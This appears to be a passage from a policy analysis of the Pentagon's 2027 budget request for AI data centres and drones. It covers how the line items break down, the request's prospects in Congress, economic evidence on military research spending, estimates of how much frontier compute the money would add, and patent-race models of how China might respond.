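### What the money would buy

Four items make up the "next generation technology and autonomy" section of the mandatory request. They add up to $102.5 billion.

| Item | Request ($ billion) | What it would buy |
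|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Drones, defences against drones, and the supplies, software and training to go with them |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centres, processors and portable computing units |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| Pace Setting Projects | 0.5 | Uses of AI in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

The Department of War plans to spend the infrastructure money on a central computing backbone, regional centres in the United States and abroad, and computers in shipping containers that units could take into the field. Some of the regional centres would sit beside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world. The regional centres would also support what the department calls a "strategic training core". That phrase suggests the department wants to train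 models as well as run them, but it doesn't give the size of the core or say whether it would try to train anything close to a frontier model.

Most of the Drone Dominance money would go on things other than drones.

| Part of Drone Dominance | Request ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones for air, sea and land, with orders large enough to encourage manufacturers | 16.85 | 31% |
| Defences against drones | 14.40 | 27% |
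| Transport and supply | 13.53 | 25% |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.50 | 8% |
| Operators, training and exercises | 4.32 | 8% |

The defences would protect more than 250 sites with fixed and mobile equipment and large numbers of interceptors. The supply money would pay for leased sites and thousands of container platforms, so that commercial carriers could move drones without military aircraft. All of this may be useful, but only the software, a twelfth of the total, is AI development in any strong sense.

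The budget tables nevertheless list all $53.6 billion in a research and development account, under "advanced component development and prototypes". An analyst who measures American investment in military technology by adding up the research accounts will therefore count leased warehouses and finished drones as research. The same group of accounts also contains about $40 billion to secure minerals and other supplies for arms manufacturers. Together, the drones and the supplies make up more than nine-tenths of the $100.5 billion of mandatory research money outside the army, navy and air force accounts.

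### $46.0 billion, $29.5 billion or $4.2 billion?

News reports have given at least three figures for the Pentagon's plan to build its own AI computing. DefenseScoop reported $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", and Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion in *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The line items at the back of the mandatory request show that both amounts are parts of the $46.0 billion total.

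| Who would hold the money | Kind of account | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement, "Major Equipment" | 29.5 |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | 12.3 |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement, "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | 4.2 |
| **Total** | | **46.0** |

The Defense Information Systems Agency runs the department's computer networks. Its $4.2 billion is the only one of the three sums on a budget line named after AI, so a search of the procurement tables for "artificial intelligence" will find only that one. The largest sum is on a line called "Major Equipment, OSD". That line also includes $1.0 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund, which would buy stakes in companies and projects, so not all of it is for computing.

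Officials speaking to DefenseScoop used "AI Arsenal" for the $29.5 billion, but the department's *Overview* applies the name to the whole $46.0 billion. Adding the arsenal and the sovereign infrastructure together as if they were separate programmes gives $75.5 billion and counts the same data centres twice.

The $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance is the least clear. Accounts of this kind usually pay for services, staff, electricity and repairs. The request also includes some computing that contractors own and run for the department, and this account might cover it. If so, around a quarter of the $46.0 billion would buy no hardware that the government owns.

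The department calls both the $46.0 billion for computing and the drone money "multi-year" investments, but doesn't say how many years they cover. If it spent the computing money evenly over four years, it would spend $11.5 billion a year. Comparing the full $46 billion with another country's spending in a single year would then make the American effort look four times as large as it is.

### How much of it is AI?

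The department's broadest figure for AI is $58.5 billion, but that includes Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. The *Overview* lists four parts: $46.0 billion for computing, $6.8 billion to put existing AI into military equipment and office work, $2.3 billion for two command systems, and $2.2 billion for research on AI methods. One of the command systems, Maven, gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff pick out targets. The four parts total $57.3 billion, and the department doesn't itemise the remaining $1.2 billion.

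On these figures, AI and command networks make up 4 per cent of the $1,450 billion request, a little less than space ($59.7 billion) and well below nuclear forces ($71.4 billion). Research on AI methods makes up about 0.15 per cent. A network that passes a radar track to a missile battery may help an army more than a better model would, but it isn't AI research, and a total that includes it is little help in predicting who will build the next frontier model.

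Drone totals are even easier to confuse because three different sums are all near $54 billion. Drone Dominance is $53.6 billion and includes defences against drones. The total for autonomous and remotely operated systems is $54.0 billion, which excludes those defences but includes about $15 billion of other unmanned equipment. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would manage Drone Dominance, has a total request of $54.6 billion. The first two totals share $39.2 billion, so adding them would count that money twice.

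All of these totals also miss some AI spending. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that headquarters buy most of their AI software from operation and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, drained those accounts. By May the department had counted $29 billion in costs and admitted that the figure was incomplete. In June the White House asked Congress for an emergency $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence, but Lackey found no money in that request set aside for the AI software that the president had just ordered the forces to adopt. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software, and he declares the interest. His account of how the military pays for the software is still plausible, and it means that units could cut back on AI tools in the same year that the department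 requests a record sum for data centres.

### Replicator and its successor

The Pentagon has tried to buy cheap drones in bulk before. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to put several thousand autonomous systems into service within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, aircraft and missiles. She planned to spend about $1 billion on it. By the August 2025 deadline, the forces had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. Some of the drones were unreliable, and others cost too much or were made too slowly. The department also struggled to find software that could control drones from different manufacturers together.

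The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator's work. It had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 would raise that to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. All but about $1 billion of the new money would be mandatory funding. The request would give a small office more to spend than the $52.9 billion the department wants for critical munitions.

More money would help with some of what went wrong with Replicator. A large, dependable order gives a manufacturer a reason to build a factory, and bigger production runs should lower the price of each drone. But the software problem needed engineers, tests and time, and the new request includes only $4.5 billion for it. The office would also have to write contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and the whole department took almost a year to commit half of its last reconciliation money. The department also wants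 to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, but support for it in the yearly defence policy bill looks "tenuous", according to a notice in Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*.

### The request in Congress

Members of both parties support more money for drones and munitions, but the appropriators, who write the spending bills, object to providing it through reconciliation. As early as June 2026, senators on the appropriations committee were calling this approach "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The committee argued that equipment the forces have to buy every year should be in the yearly bill. A reconciliation law goes through different committees on a different timetable, so a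 programme that depends on both laws can end up with only part of its money.

Appropriators have their own interest here, because reconciliation takes decisions away from them, but their practical argument is good. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps programmes funded at last year's level. The Senate committee points out that a stopgap doesn't extend money from a reconciliation law. It also thinks manufacturers will be slow to build factories on the basis of a single payment. The administration had asked for $43.4 billion of one-time money to start multi-year munitions contracts, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms".

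AI data centres may suit one-time funding better than missiles do, because construction is a large one-off cost. But their processors need replacing every few years, and electricity must be paid for every month. House members have raised a separate concern about the buildings, and their defence bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

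Emil Michael said in June that without reconciliation the department would make "trade-offs" against its most sophisticated weapons to buy more drones, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. Drones could then go ahead at the expense of aircraft or ships. Secretary Hegseth was still asking for the reconciliation money in mid-October, when he sought $50 billion to expand production of autonomous systems, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

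The Senate Appropriations Committee published its own draft in November, and it differs greatly from the request. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republican majority, says that the draft moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the yearly bill. Drones and defences against them get $6.2 billion. That includes an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about an eighteenth of the mandatory money the department wanted for it. If the draft also keeps the roughly $1 billion of discretionary money in the original request, the group's budget would still be about 18 times what it was in 2026. The committee also spread its drone money across the services instead of leaving it all with one office, so supporters of large, concentrated spending would get a smaller and less concentrated programme than the department requested.

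The draft gives AI computing little, if any, money. MeriTalk lists Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities that the committee moved into the yearly bill, but doesn't mention the data centres. The committee's figures also leave little room for them. Munitions contracts account for $40.6 billion, Golden Dome for $9.4 billion, the F-35 fighter for $5.7 billion and the drone group for $3 billion. If all of that comes out of the $69 billion, about $10 billion remains, and some of it probably goes to space radar and communications. Even if AI computing got the whole remainder, it would receive less than a quarter of the $46.0 billion.

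The committee's total of $1,072.7 billion is almost exactly what the administration requested for the programmes in this bill. The committee added $92 billion in the areas it cared about, so it must have cut roughly as much elsewhere. Part of the saving comes from paying for several ships in instalments. To fund the data centres in full through the yearly bill, Congress would have to cut another $46 billion from other programmes or raise the total.

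All these Senate figures come from a draft bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). It is marked for use by the committee and its staff in preparing for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill. The full Senate would still have to pass it, and the House would have to agree to the same text.

### The December deadline

Government funding was due to run out on 11 December 2026, under a stopgap that President Trump had signed in September. As of 30 November, none of the 12 yearly spending bills had become law; the House had passed three and the Senate none (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, told reporters in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the bills, only about another stopgap until February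 or March. He called this "just the reality of where we're at today" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

By 2 December the talks centred on a stopgap lasting until late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. The main obstacle was the Iran war, since many Democrats wanted the bill to forbid spending on offensive operations. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the package might also include the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill, which would authorise $1.14 trillion. But an authorisation act sets policy and recommends amounts, and the department can't spend the money until Congress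 appropriates it.

A stopgap would hold the drone group near its 2026 level of $225.9 million a year unless Congress made an exception. The White House sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wanted. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, mentions defence items on the list including $5 billion for Golden Dome, more than $20 billion for submarines, and help for munitions production, but nothing for AI data centres or drones. A list of exceptions shows what an administration thinks can't wait four months, so the omission is some evidence that the White House puts submarines ahead of AI computing when it has to choose.

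The $350 billion reconciliation bill had even worse prospects. In November Trump urged the Senate to pass it "IMMEDIATELY", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. The same month Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size "is not going to happen". He thought a version with around $100 billion for defence had a better chance, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reported. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January, after which Republicans can't pass a law without Democratic votes.

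On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded that the administration was no longer considering reconciliation for the coming year and would look for "different vehicles" to reach a defence total of about $1.5 trillion. At that point no bill included the planned $46.0 billion, and the alternatives to reconciliation would need Democratic votes. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that Senate Republicans had become open to a bipartisan deal on defence funding, so some of the money may still arrive. But munitions, submarines and Golden Dome all have better-placed supporters than the data centres.

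### Against private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American builders of data centres, planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. This is capital spending, which goes into buildings and equipment. The $285.9 billion that investors put into AI companies in 2025 is a different kind of investment, so adding the two would be a mistake.

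The Pentagon's $46.0 billion is about 6 per cent of the $725 billion the four companies planned to invest in 2026, or 23 days of their spending. Spread over four years, it would be under 2 per cent of that sum each year. The comparison isn't exact, since the $725 billion also includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, but no reasonable correction would make the Pentagon's sum the larger one. If Congress rejected the whole $46.0 billion, the effect on total American compute would be hard to see.

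A small military share can still matter if it pays for data centres for classified work, which companies have little reason to build. The combined total also overstates the computing the military could use in a crisis, because companies have promised most of their capacity to customers and much of it isn't cleared for classified material.

### Do the sums amount to an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former soldier and Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has made the best-known argument that military spending on AI does not amount to an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) notes that scholars reserve the term for rivals who build up their forces abnormally fast in response to each other. Military spending on AI was far below that level. At the time, AI made up less than 1 per cent of American defence spending, according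 to estimates that mainly covered research and development.

Scharre made that argument in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT and before the war in Ukraine showed what cheap drones could do, so it needs checking against newer figures. The closest match to what he counted is the $2.2 billion for AI research plus the $6.8 billion for putting AI to use, which together make up 0.6 per cent of the 2027 request. His figure has held up well on that like-for-like measure. Adding data centres and command networks raises the share to 4 per cent, and adding autonomous systems as well raises it to nearly 8 per cent, if the two categories don't overlap. An arms race in one technology can take up a small share of the budget, and 8 per cent of $1,450 billion is more than most countries spend on their armed forces.

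Congress hasn't approved those larger sums. Without the reconciliation law, the $58.5 billion for AI and command networks would fall to $12.5 billion at most, or about 1.1 per cent of the $1.1 trillion that would remain. Scharre's conclusion therefore still fits the money the Pentagon has, though it would be much harder to defend if Congress granted the full request.

The share of the budget is only part of his test, which also depends on how fast spending grows and whether each side is reacting to the other. A 240-fold increase for one office in one year is abnormal, even from a small base. But the American figures alone can't show whether China and the United States are responding to each other.

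Scharre thought the competition was dangerous even without an arms race. His earlier article *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, because it could push every side to put unsafe systems into service. That danger doesn't depend much on the size of the budget. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models costs very little next to a data centre, but it leaves testers far less time to find faults in those models.

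## Estimating what military funding adds

The Pentagon wants $46.0 billion for AI computing. If that money increased computing evenly across the American industry, the country's training compute would reach each new level about two weeks sooner. If all of it went to the largest single training project, that project would gain about two months. A gain of two months would matter in a lead of half a year, but two weeks would be hard to notice.

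Computing is also where private companies need the least help. Beyond computing, defence money can fund research that companies avoid, guaranteed purchases from them, data and secure buildings for their use, and training. Economists have measured the effects of most of these in earlier programmes, with mixed results.

### Research that companies avoid

Companies pay for research when they expect to earn the money back, so they tend to neglect work that rivals could copy, that might take twenty years to pay off, or that only an army would want. Few private investors, for example, would fund a way to check how a targeting model behaves when an enemy jams its sensors.

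Public research can increase private research, because a laboratory that a firm builds for a military contract can serve commercial projects too, and discoveries spread to other firms. It can also reduce private research if suitable engineers are scarce and the government hires them first.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured which effect is stronger. Governments may choose to support industries that are already growing, or ones in trouble, so simply comparing industries wouldn't show which is stronger. But defence research budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the prospects of, say, the chemical industry. The economists therefore took each country's yearly change in defence research spending, divided it among industries in fixed proportions, and used only the changes in public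 research spending that this calculation predicted.

The main data cover 26 industries in mostly rich OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies' own research spending rose by about 5 per cent the next year. In records of about 12,500 French firms, the same increase in a firm's government funding raised its own research spending by only 1.2 per cent. Both results suggest that government funding leads companies to spend more of their own money on research, an effect called crowding in.

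The dollar effect depends on how much private research an industry already does. Moretti and colleagues estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. The same formula gives $6 for each public dollar at the average for all the industries, because private research is much larger than public research in most of them.

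In AI the imbalance is so extreme that the formula breaks down. If the $2.2 billion the Pentagon wants for research on AI methods were the government's whole contribution, and it doubled, the formula would predict a 43 per cent rise in private AI research (2^0.518 ≈ 1.43), which is not credible. The effect may well be in the same direction in AI, at least for research that companies neglect, but the formula is no guide to its size.

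The evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, read budgets, speeches and committee reports to learn why Congress changed the research funding of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They found 257 large changes and set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. They then estimated what happened to the American economy in the 15 years after a change. For each extra dollar of defence research capital (the accumulated value of past research), private research capital rose by up to 85 cents, peaking after about five years, and later fell by up to 88 cents.

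Moretti and colleagues could easily have missed a reversal like this. If companies merely do research sooner when defence money arrives, a study of the next year's spending will include the gain but not the later loss. However, the estimates of the reversal are uncertain because they extend 15 years ahead and come from a single country. Even a temporary gain could be useful in AI, where the lead is a matter of months.

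Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimated the effect on productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Each dollar of civilian research capital raised yearly output by roughly $1.40 to $2.10. The estimates for defence research varied too much to support any conclusion. One possible reason is that defence increases went mostly into development, the work of turning known science into a product, while more of the civilian increases went into basic research. Secrecy may also keep military results from spreading, or those results may take more than 15 years to spread.

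The finding weakens the case for defence research as a way to lead in the economic use of AI, but it is little evidence about military systems in use. The military may still have got good value, since a quieter submarine can be worth its cost to the navy while adding nothing to business productivity.

### A promised customer

A likely buyer can help a young company more than a grant, because investors want evidence that someone will pay for the product. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies the Air Force's part of a federal programme that gives small firms money to develop technology. The Air Force used to name the product it wanted, often in detail. In one competition, it asked for a durable, electrically conductive material to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought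 the Air Force might need.

Three evaluators score each proposal, and the Air Force funds those that rank above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

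Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points, from an average of about 7 per cent, and the chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme. The Air Force therefore risked repeatedly paying the same firms for work it never adopted.

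The open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so the Air Force might simply have found better applicants. But Howell and colleagues also found benefits among firms that had previously entered the conventional competitions. They think the open awards worked partly because winners could show investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, got its first federal contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

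This result probably carries over to AI better than most, because many of the firms worked on technology with civilian uses and private investors were already active in their markets. It should apply to start-ups that make drone software or specialised military models. It is much less relevant to Google, which doesn't need an Air Force award to persuade investors.

The gain to the country may also be smaller than the gain to the winning firm. A venture fund that invests in a winner might otherwise have put the money into another start-up, perhaps one that fell just below the cutoff. A comparison of winners with losers would still count the investment as a benefit of the award.

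### Secure sites and data

Some inputs are hard for a company to get with money alone. To train a model on classified sonar recordings, for example, a company would need permission, staff with security clearances and a building that meets the government's rules. A larger commercial data centre would not replace these, so public money for secure sites and data preparation probably displaces little private investment.

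The best evidence on the value of government data comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied facial recognition software firms that won contracts from the Chinese police. They judged how much surveillance video each contract gave a firm access to from the police agency's capacity to collect it. Firms with access to a great deal of video went on to write substantially more commercial software than firms with access to very little, because footage that helps a firm build a product for the police can also help it build one for private customers.

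The Pentagon has data that no company owns, including radar tracks, sonar recordings and aircraft repair records. Repair records could help a company sell maintenance software to airlines, much as police footage helped the Chinese firms. Sonar recordings have few commercial uses, so most of the benefit would stay with the navy. That benefit might last longer than a lead in general models, because a rival that copied the method would still need the recordings.

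In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues warn that state demand for AI can distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. A programmer who spends a year on surveillance software can't spend that year improving a medical model, even if some of the code is later useful elsewhere.

### People and places

During the Second World War, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development made one of the country's largest public investments in applied research. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the resulting inventions and found that the investment created technology clusters, places where related firms and laboratories gather and attract others. High-tech start-ups and jobs grew in these clusters until at least the 1970s, long after the office had closed. The wartime funding also permanently shifted American invention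 towards the technologies the office had supported.

This is the strongest evidence that a burst of military money can have lasting effects, but it is hard to apply to AI. Gross and Sampat caution in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that there are limits to generalising from the war. AI already has clusters, especially around San Francisco, and private investors built most of them. A data centre on a remote military base employs few researchers and is unlikely to start another cluster. The wartime effects also unfolded over decades, whereas the American lead in models is about half a year.

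Training researchers also takes years. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of new doctorates in science and engineering didn't rise until seven or eight years after an increase in civilian research funding. Increases in defence research funding didn't bring the same consistent gains in this and similar measures. A training programme that began in 2027 would therefore produce few new AI researchers before the mid-2030s, and until then military projects would have to hire people who already have the skills.

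Whether military hiring hurts private laboratories depends on how many qualified researchers there are. Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding was associated with more research workers and only slightly higher pay, which suggests that firms could recruit from other industries or countries. Military AI projects may find this harder because many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a security clearance. If a secret project hires an American from a private laboratory instead, the laboratory has to replace someone who took years to train.

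### Where the gain can disappear

Military orders for advanced chips can crowd out private buyers because factories can make only a limited number each year. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of private orders, so private customers have to wait.

Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that a company could obtain only about 10 to 40 per cent of the existing supply of chips, or of data-centre power if it spread a training run over several sites. The Pentagon would bid against several such companies for the same supply.

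It is hard to detect when military funding pays for what companies would have built anyway. For example, the Pentagon might agree to rent a third of a data centre that a company plans to build in Texas. The budget would then show new military computing. But without the deal, the company would have built the same data centre and rented that third to a bank, so the deal gives the military more capacity without increasing the country's total.

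If a military laboratory found a general improvement in training AI models, the government would have to choose between letting foreign developers use it and withholding it from most of American industry. For example, if the laboratory published a way to train models with 20 per cent less compute, Chinese developers could use it as well as American ones. If the laboratory kept the method secret, only its own models would benefit. Secrecy makes sense for a method that helps only weapons.

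Moretti and colleagues found that when other countries raised public research in an industry by 10 per cent, private research in the same industry at home rose by 1.5 to 9 per cent in most of their comparisons. The effect was largest between countries that patent similar technologies. Research that companies paid for themselves had no such effect, and foreign rivals sometimes cut back in response. The economists suggest the difference may arise because governments fund more basic research or require firms to publish.

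These data don't cover China, which isn't in the OECD, but China works on much the same AI technologies as the United States. If the pattern holds, some of the open research the Pentagon pays for would encourage Chinese companies to invest more, even if the Chinese government didn't feel threatened. Secret defence research would benefit Chinese companies less, but it would also do less for American ones.

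Military money can also displace civilian research in the federal budget. In 2016 the government spent $78.1 billion on defence research, or 57 per cent of all its research money, according to Moretti and colleagues. That left about $58 billion for all civilian research. The Pentagon's request for AI computing equals almost four-fifths of that civilian total, although the request is for a multi-year purchase, the total covers only one year, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

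Congress has seldom paid for defence research by cutting civilian research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that an extra dollar of defence research capital came with up to 93 cents more civilian research capital. Cuts to reduce the deficit have also fallen mostly on defence research in recent decades. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that future cuts aimed at civilian research could do more harm to growth. If Congress did move money from civilian science to military data centres, it would give up a high measured return for spending whose return economists have not measured.

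### Two weeks for $46 billion

To estimate what the computing money would add to frontier training, we need some assumptions:

1. Congress approves the full $46.0 billion, and the Pentagon spends all of it in one year on data centres and the hardware in them.
2. The Pentagon gets as much computing for each dollar as private companies do.
3. Private companies invest neither less nor more as a result.
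4. Private investment is $725 billion a year, the sum that the four largest builders of data centres planned for 2026.
5. Training compute rises in proportion to total investment.
6. Without the extra money, training compute grows fivefold a year.

The Pentagon's $46.0 billion is 6.3 per cent of $725 billion, so the United States would have 6.3 per cent more training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the industry would make the same gain by itself in 14 days (ln 1.063 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.038 years), so the money would put American training about two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be.

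Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Extra training compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 14 days |
| The Pentagon spreads the money evenly over five years | 1.3% | 3 days |
| Half of the chips would have gone to private companies | 3.2% | 7 days |
| Each public dollar draws in 85 cents of private investment | 11.7% | 25 days |
| Training compute grows only threefold a year | 6.3% | 20 days |

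The 85 cents is the peak effect that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for defence research. It is probably too high here, because they studied research spending and most of this money would buy equipment. Even with this estimate, the gain is under a month. The five-year figure also assumes that private investment stops growing, so the true gain would be even smaller.

A two-week gain in compute does not necessarily extend the lead over China by two weeks, because models also improve through better methods. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the lead, so a 6.3 per cent increase would add about nine days. If Chinese developers recovered half of this gain through distillation, four or five days would remain.

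The estimate applies only to frontier models. A unit that can't run any good model on its classified data would benefit greatly from a machine that can, even though the machine would barely change national training compute.

### Putting the money into one training effort

Concentration changes the answer because no single project has the whole industry's computing power. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that bringing American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now. This implies that the largest project now has a fifth to a quarter of the total. If investment is divided in the same way, the largest project receives $145 billion to $181 billion of the $725 billion.

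Adding $46.0 billion to this project would raise its compute by 25 to 32 per cent. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would extend the lead by 51 to 63 days. This is four times the earlier estimate because all the money goes to the leading project.

This calculation also depends on the company dividing the new computing between training and other work as it does now, and still spending as much of its own money as it had planned. The second assumption is doubtful, because a company that intended to invest $160 billion might accept $46 billion from the government and reduce its own contribution, which would shrink the gain towards zero.

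The Pentagon could instead build one large machine. Berg and Ho assume that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware, that chips deliver 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, and that a training run lasts 100 days with the chips at 40 per cent of their full speed. By their method, $46.0 billion of mid-2027 chips could perform about 10^28 calculations in one run, roughly 450 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023.

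Such a machine would probably start out behind the industry. If the largest private training run has grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, it should reach the same size in about January 2027, a year before a government machine that started running in January 2028. At fourfold growth, the gap would be about five months. Congress hasn't approved the money, so even a 2028 start looks optimistic.

Merging private projects has a much larger effect than adding $46.0 billion. Merging would provide four to five times as much compute, which is worth 10 to 12 months if compute grows fivefold a year. Berg and Ho also estimate the gain at about a year. Adding the Pentagon's $46.0 billion to the merged project would gain only another two weeks, because the money would again be 6.3 per cent of the total. The merged project would gain its year by taking chips that companies now use to train competing models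 or serve customers, so the country as a whole would have no more compute than before.

Berg and Ho's full national project would add government money on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. At its peak, NASA spent about 0.8 per cent of the country's output, a share worth $244 billion a year when they wrote in July 2025. They estimate that with that much money for three years, and with private compute under one organisation, the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

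The two-year lead assumes that the industry grows about fourfold a year. If it instead grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would reach the same size around the end of 2028, and the project would be only one year ahead.

Private investment has also grown enough since 2025 to change the comparison. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would total $732 billion, 16 times the Pentagon's request but only about as much as four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. At that level, the government would no longer far outspend the private sector, so most of a national project's advantage would have to come from merging.

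Berg and Ho think the electricity would be available. Their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and they point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. But they note that much of this capacity is already meant for data centres, so the project would again take an input from private companies.

The calculation leaves out several obstacles that would each reduce the gain. Large orders would push up chip prices, and a war over Taiwan could interrupt supply. Developers also normally do a series of smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money can't make them all happen at once.

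A year's advantage in compute would also produce less than a year's lead over China. Under the Institute for Progress estimate, four to five times as much compute is worth about seven months of lead, or between three and four months if Chinese developers could still distill the resulting models. To prevent distillation from halving the lead, the project would have to withhold its best model from the public, including American businesses.

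## Predicting whether a rival gives way or matches

The estimates of what military funding would add, from a few days to about a year, assume that China keeps to its existing plans. The gain would be larger if China gave up competing and smaller if it spent more in reply. Economists and political scientists have modelled both reactions. In general, a follower gives up when it has no chance of overtaking and gets nothing for coming second. AI doesn't fit that description well, so China is more likely to match at least part of an American increase. We can't predict how large a part from these models, because each one assumes the strength of the reaction.

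### When the follower quits

A patent race is simple to analyse because only the winner gets the patent. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when the firm that is behind should quit, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their basic case, two firms each pay a cost c for every month of research. A firm's chance of making the discovery in a given month, μ, rises with its experience. If the patent is worth V, a month of research has an expected value of μV − c, which is negative at first and positive later. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to expect a profit, but if both stay until the discovery, both should expect to lose money.

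Under these assumptions, any head start, however small, makes the follower quit at once. If both firms carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience for staying in to pay off even against a determined rival. From then on it would never leave, and the follower, still short of that point, would have to quit. The follower foresees this, so it spends nothing. It quits even though the discovery depends partly on luck and its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's.

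This result is the best theoretical support for "enduring strategic advantage", but Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that it fails easily. Suppose research has two stages, such as finding a workable idea and turning it into a design. A firm that trails in the first stage may get lucky and find an idea before the leader does. Its chance of winning the patent then jumps, perhaps enough to make the old leader quit. A follower with a realistic hope of overtaking the leader this way may keep spending.

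A follower can also catch up before the leader notices. In another version of the race, the firms advance in steps, and each learns what the other has done only at the end of each period. One step costs little, but taking two at once costs more than twice as much. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out. When the firms are level and near the end, both advance as fast as they can.

A follower that is one step behind has to gamble. Suppose the patent is worth 100, walking one step costs 8, sprinting two steps costs 20, and the leader needs one more step to finish. If the follower sprints while the leader walks, they tie, and the follower has an even chance of the patent, worth 50. If the leader sprints too, the follower has wasted 20. For neither side to be predictable, the leader must sprint 60 per cent of the time, since a 40 per cent chance of a tie worth 50 just covers the follower's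 cost. The follower sprints 24 per cent of the time and otherwise quits. If the patent were worth 200, the leader would have to sprint 80 per cent of the time. A larger prize also keeps close followers in the race when the finish is further away, but a follower two steps behind still drops out.

The sooner the leader can see what the follower is doing, the closer behind the follower must be to stay in the race. Poor American intelligence about Chinese laboratories therefore gives China a reason to keep competing.

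### Wanting the prize more

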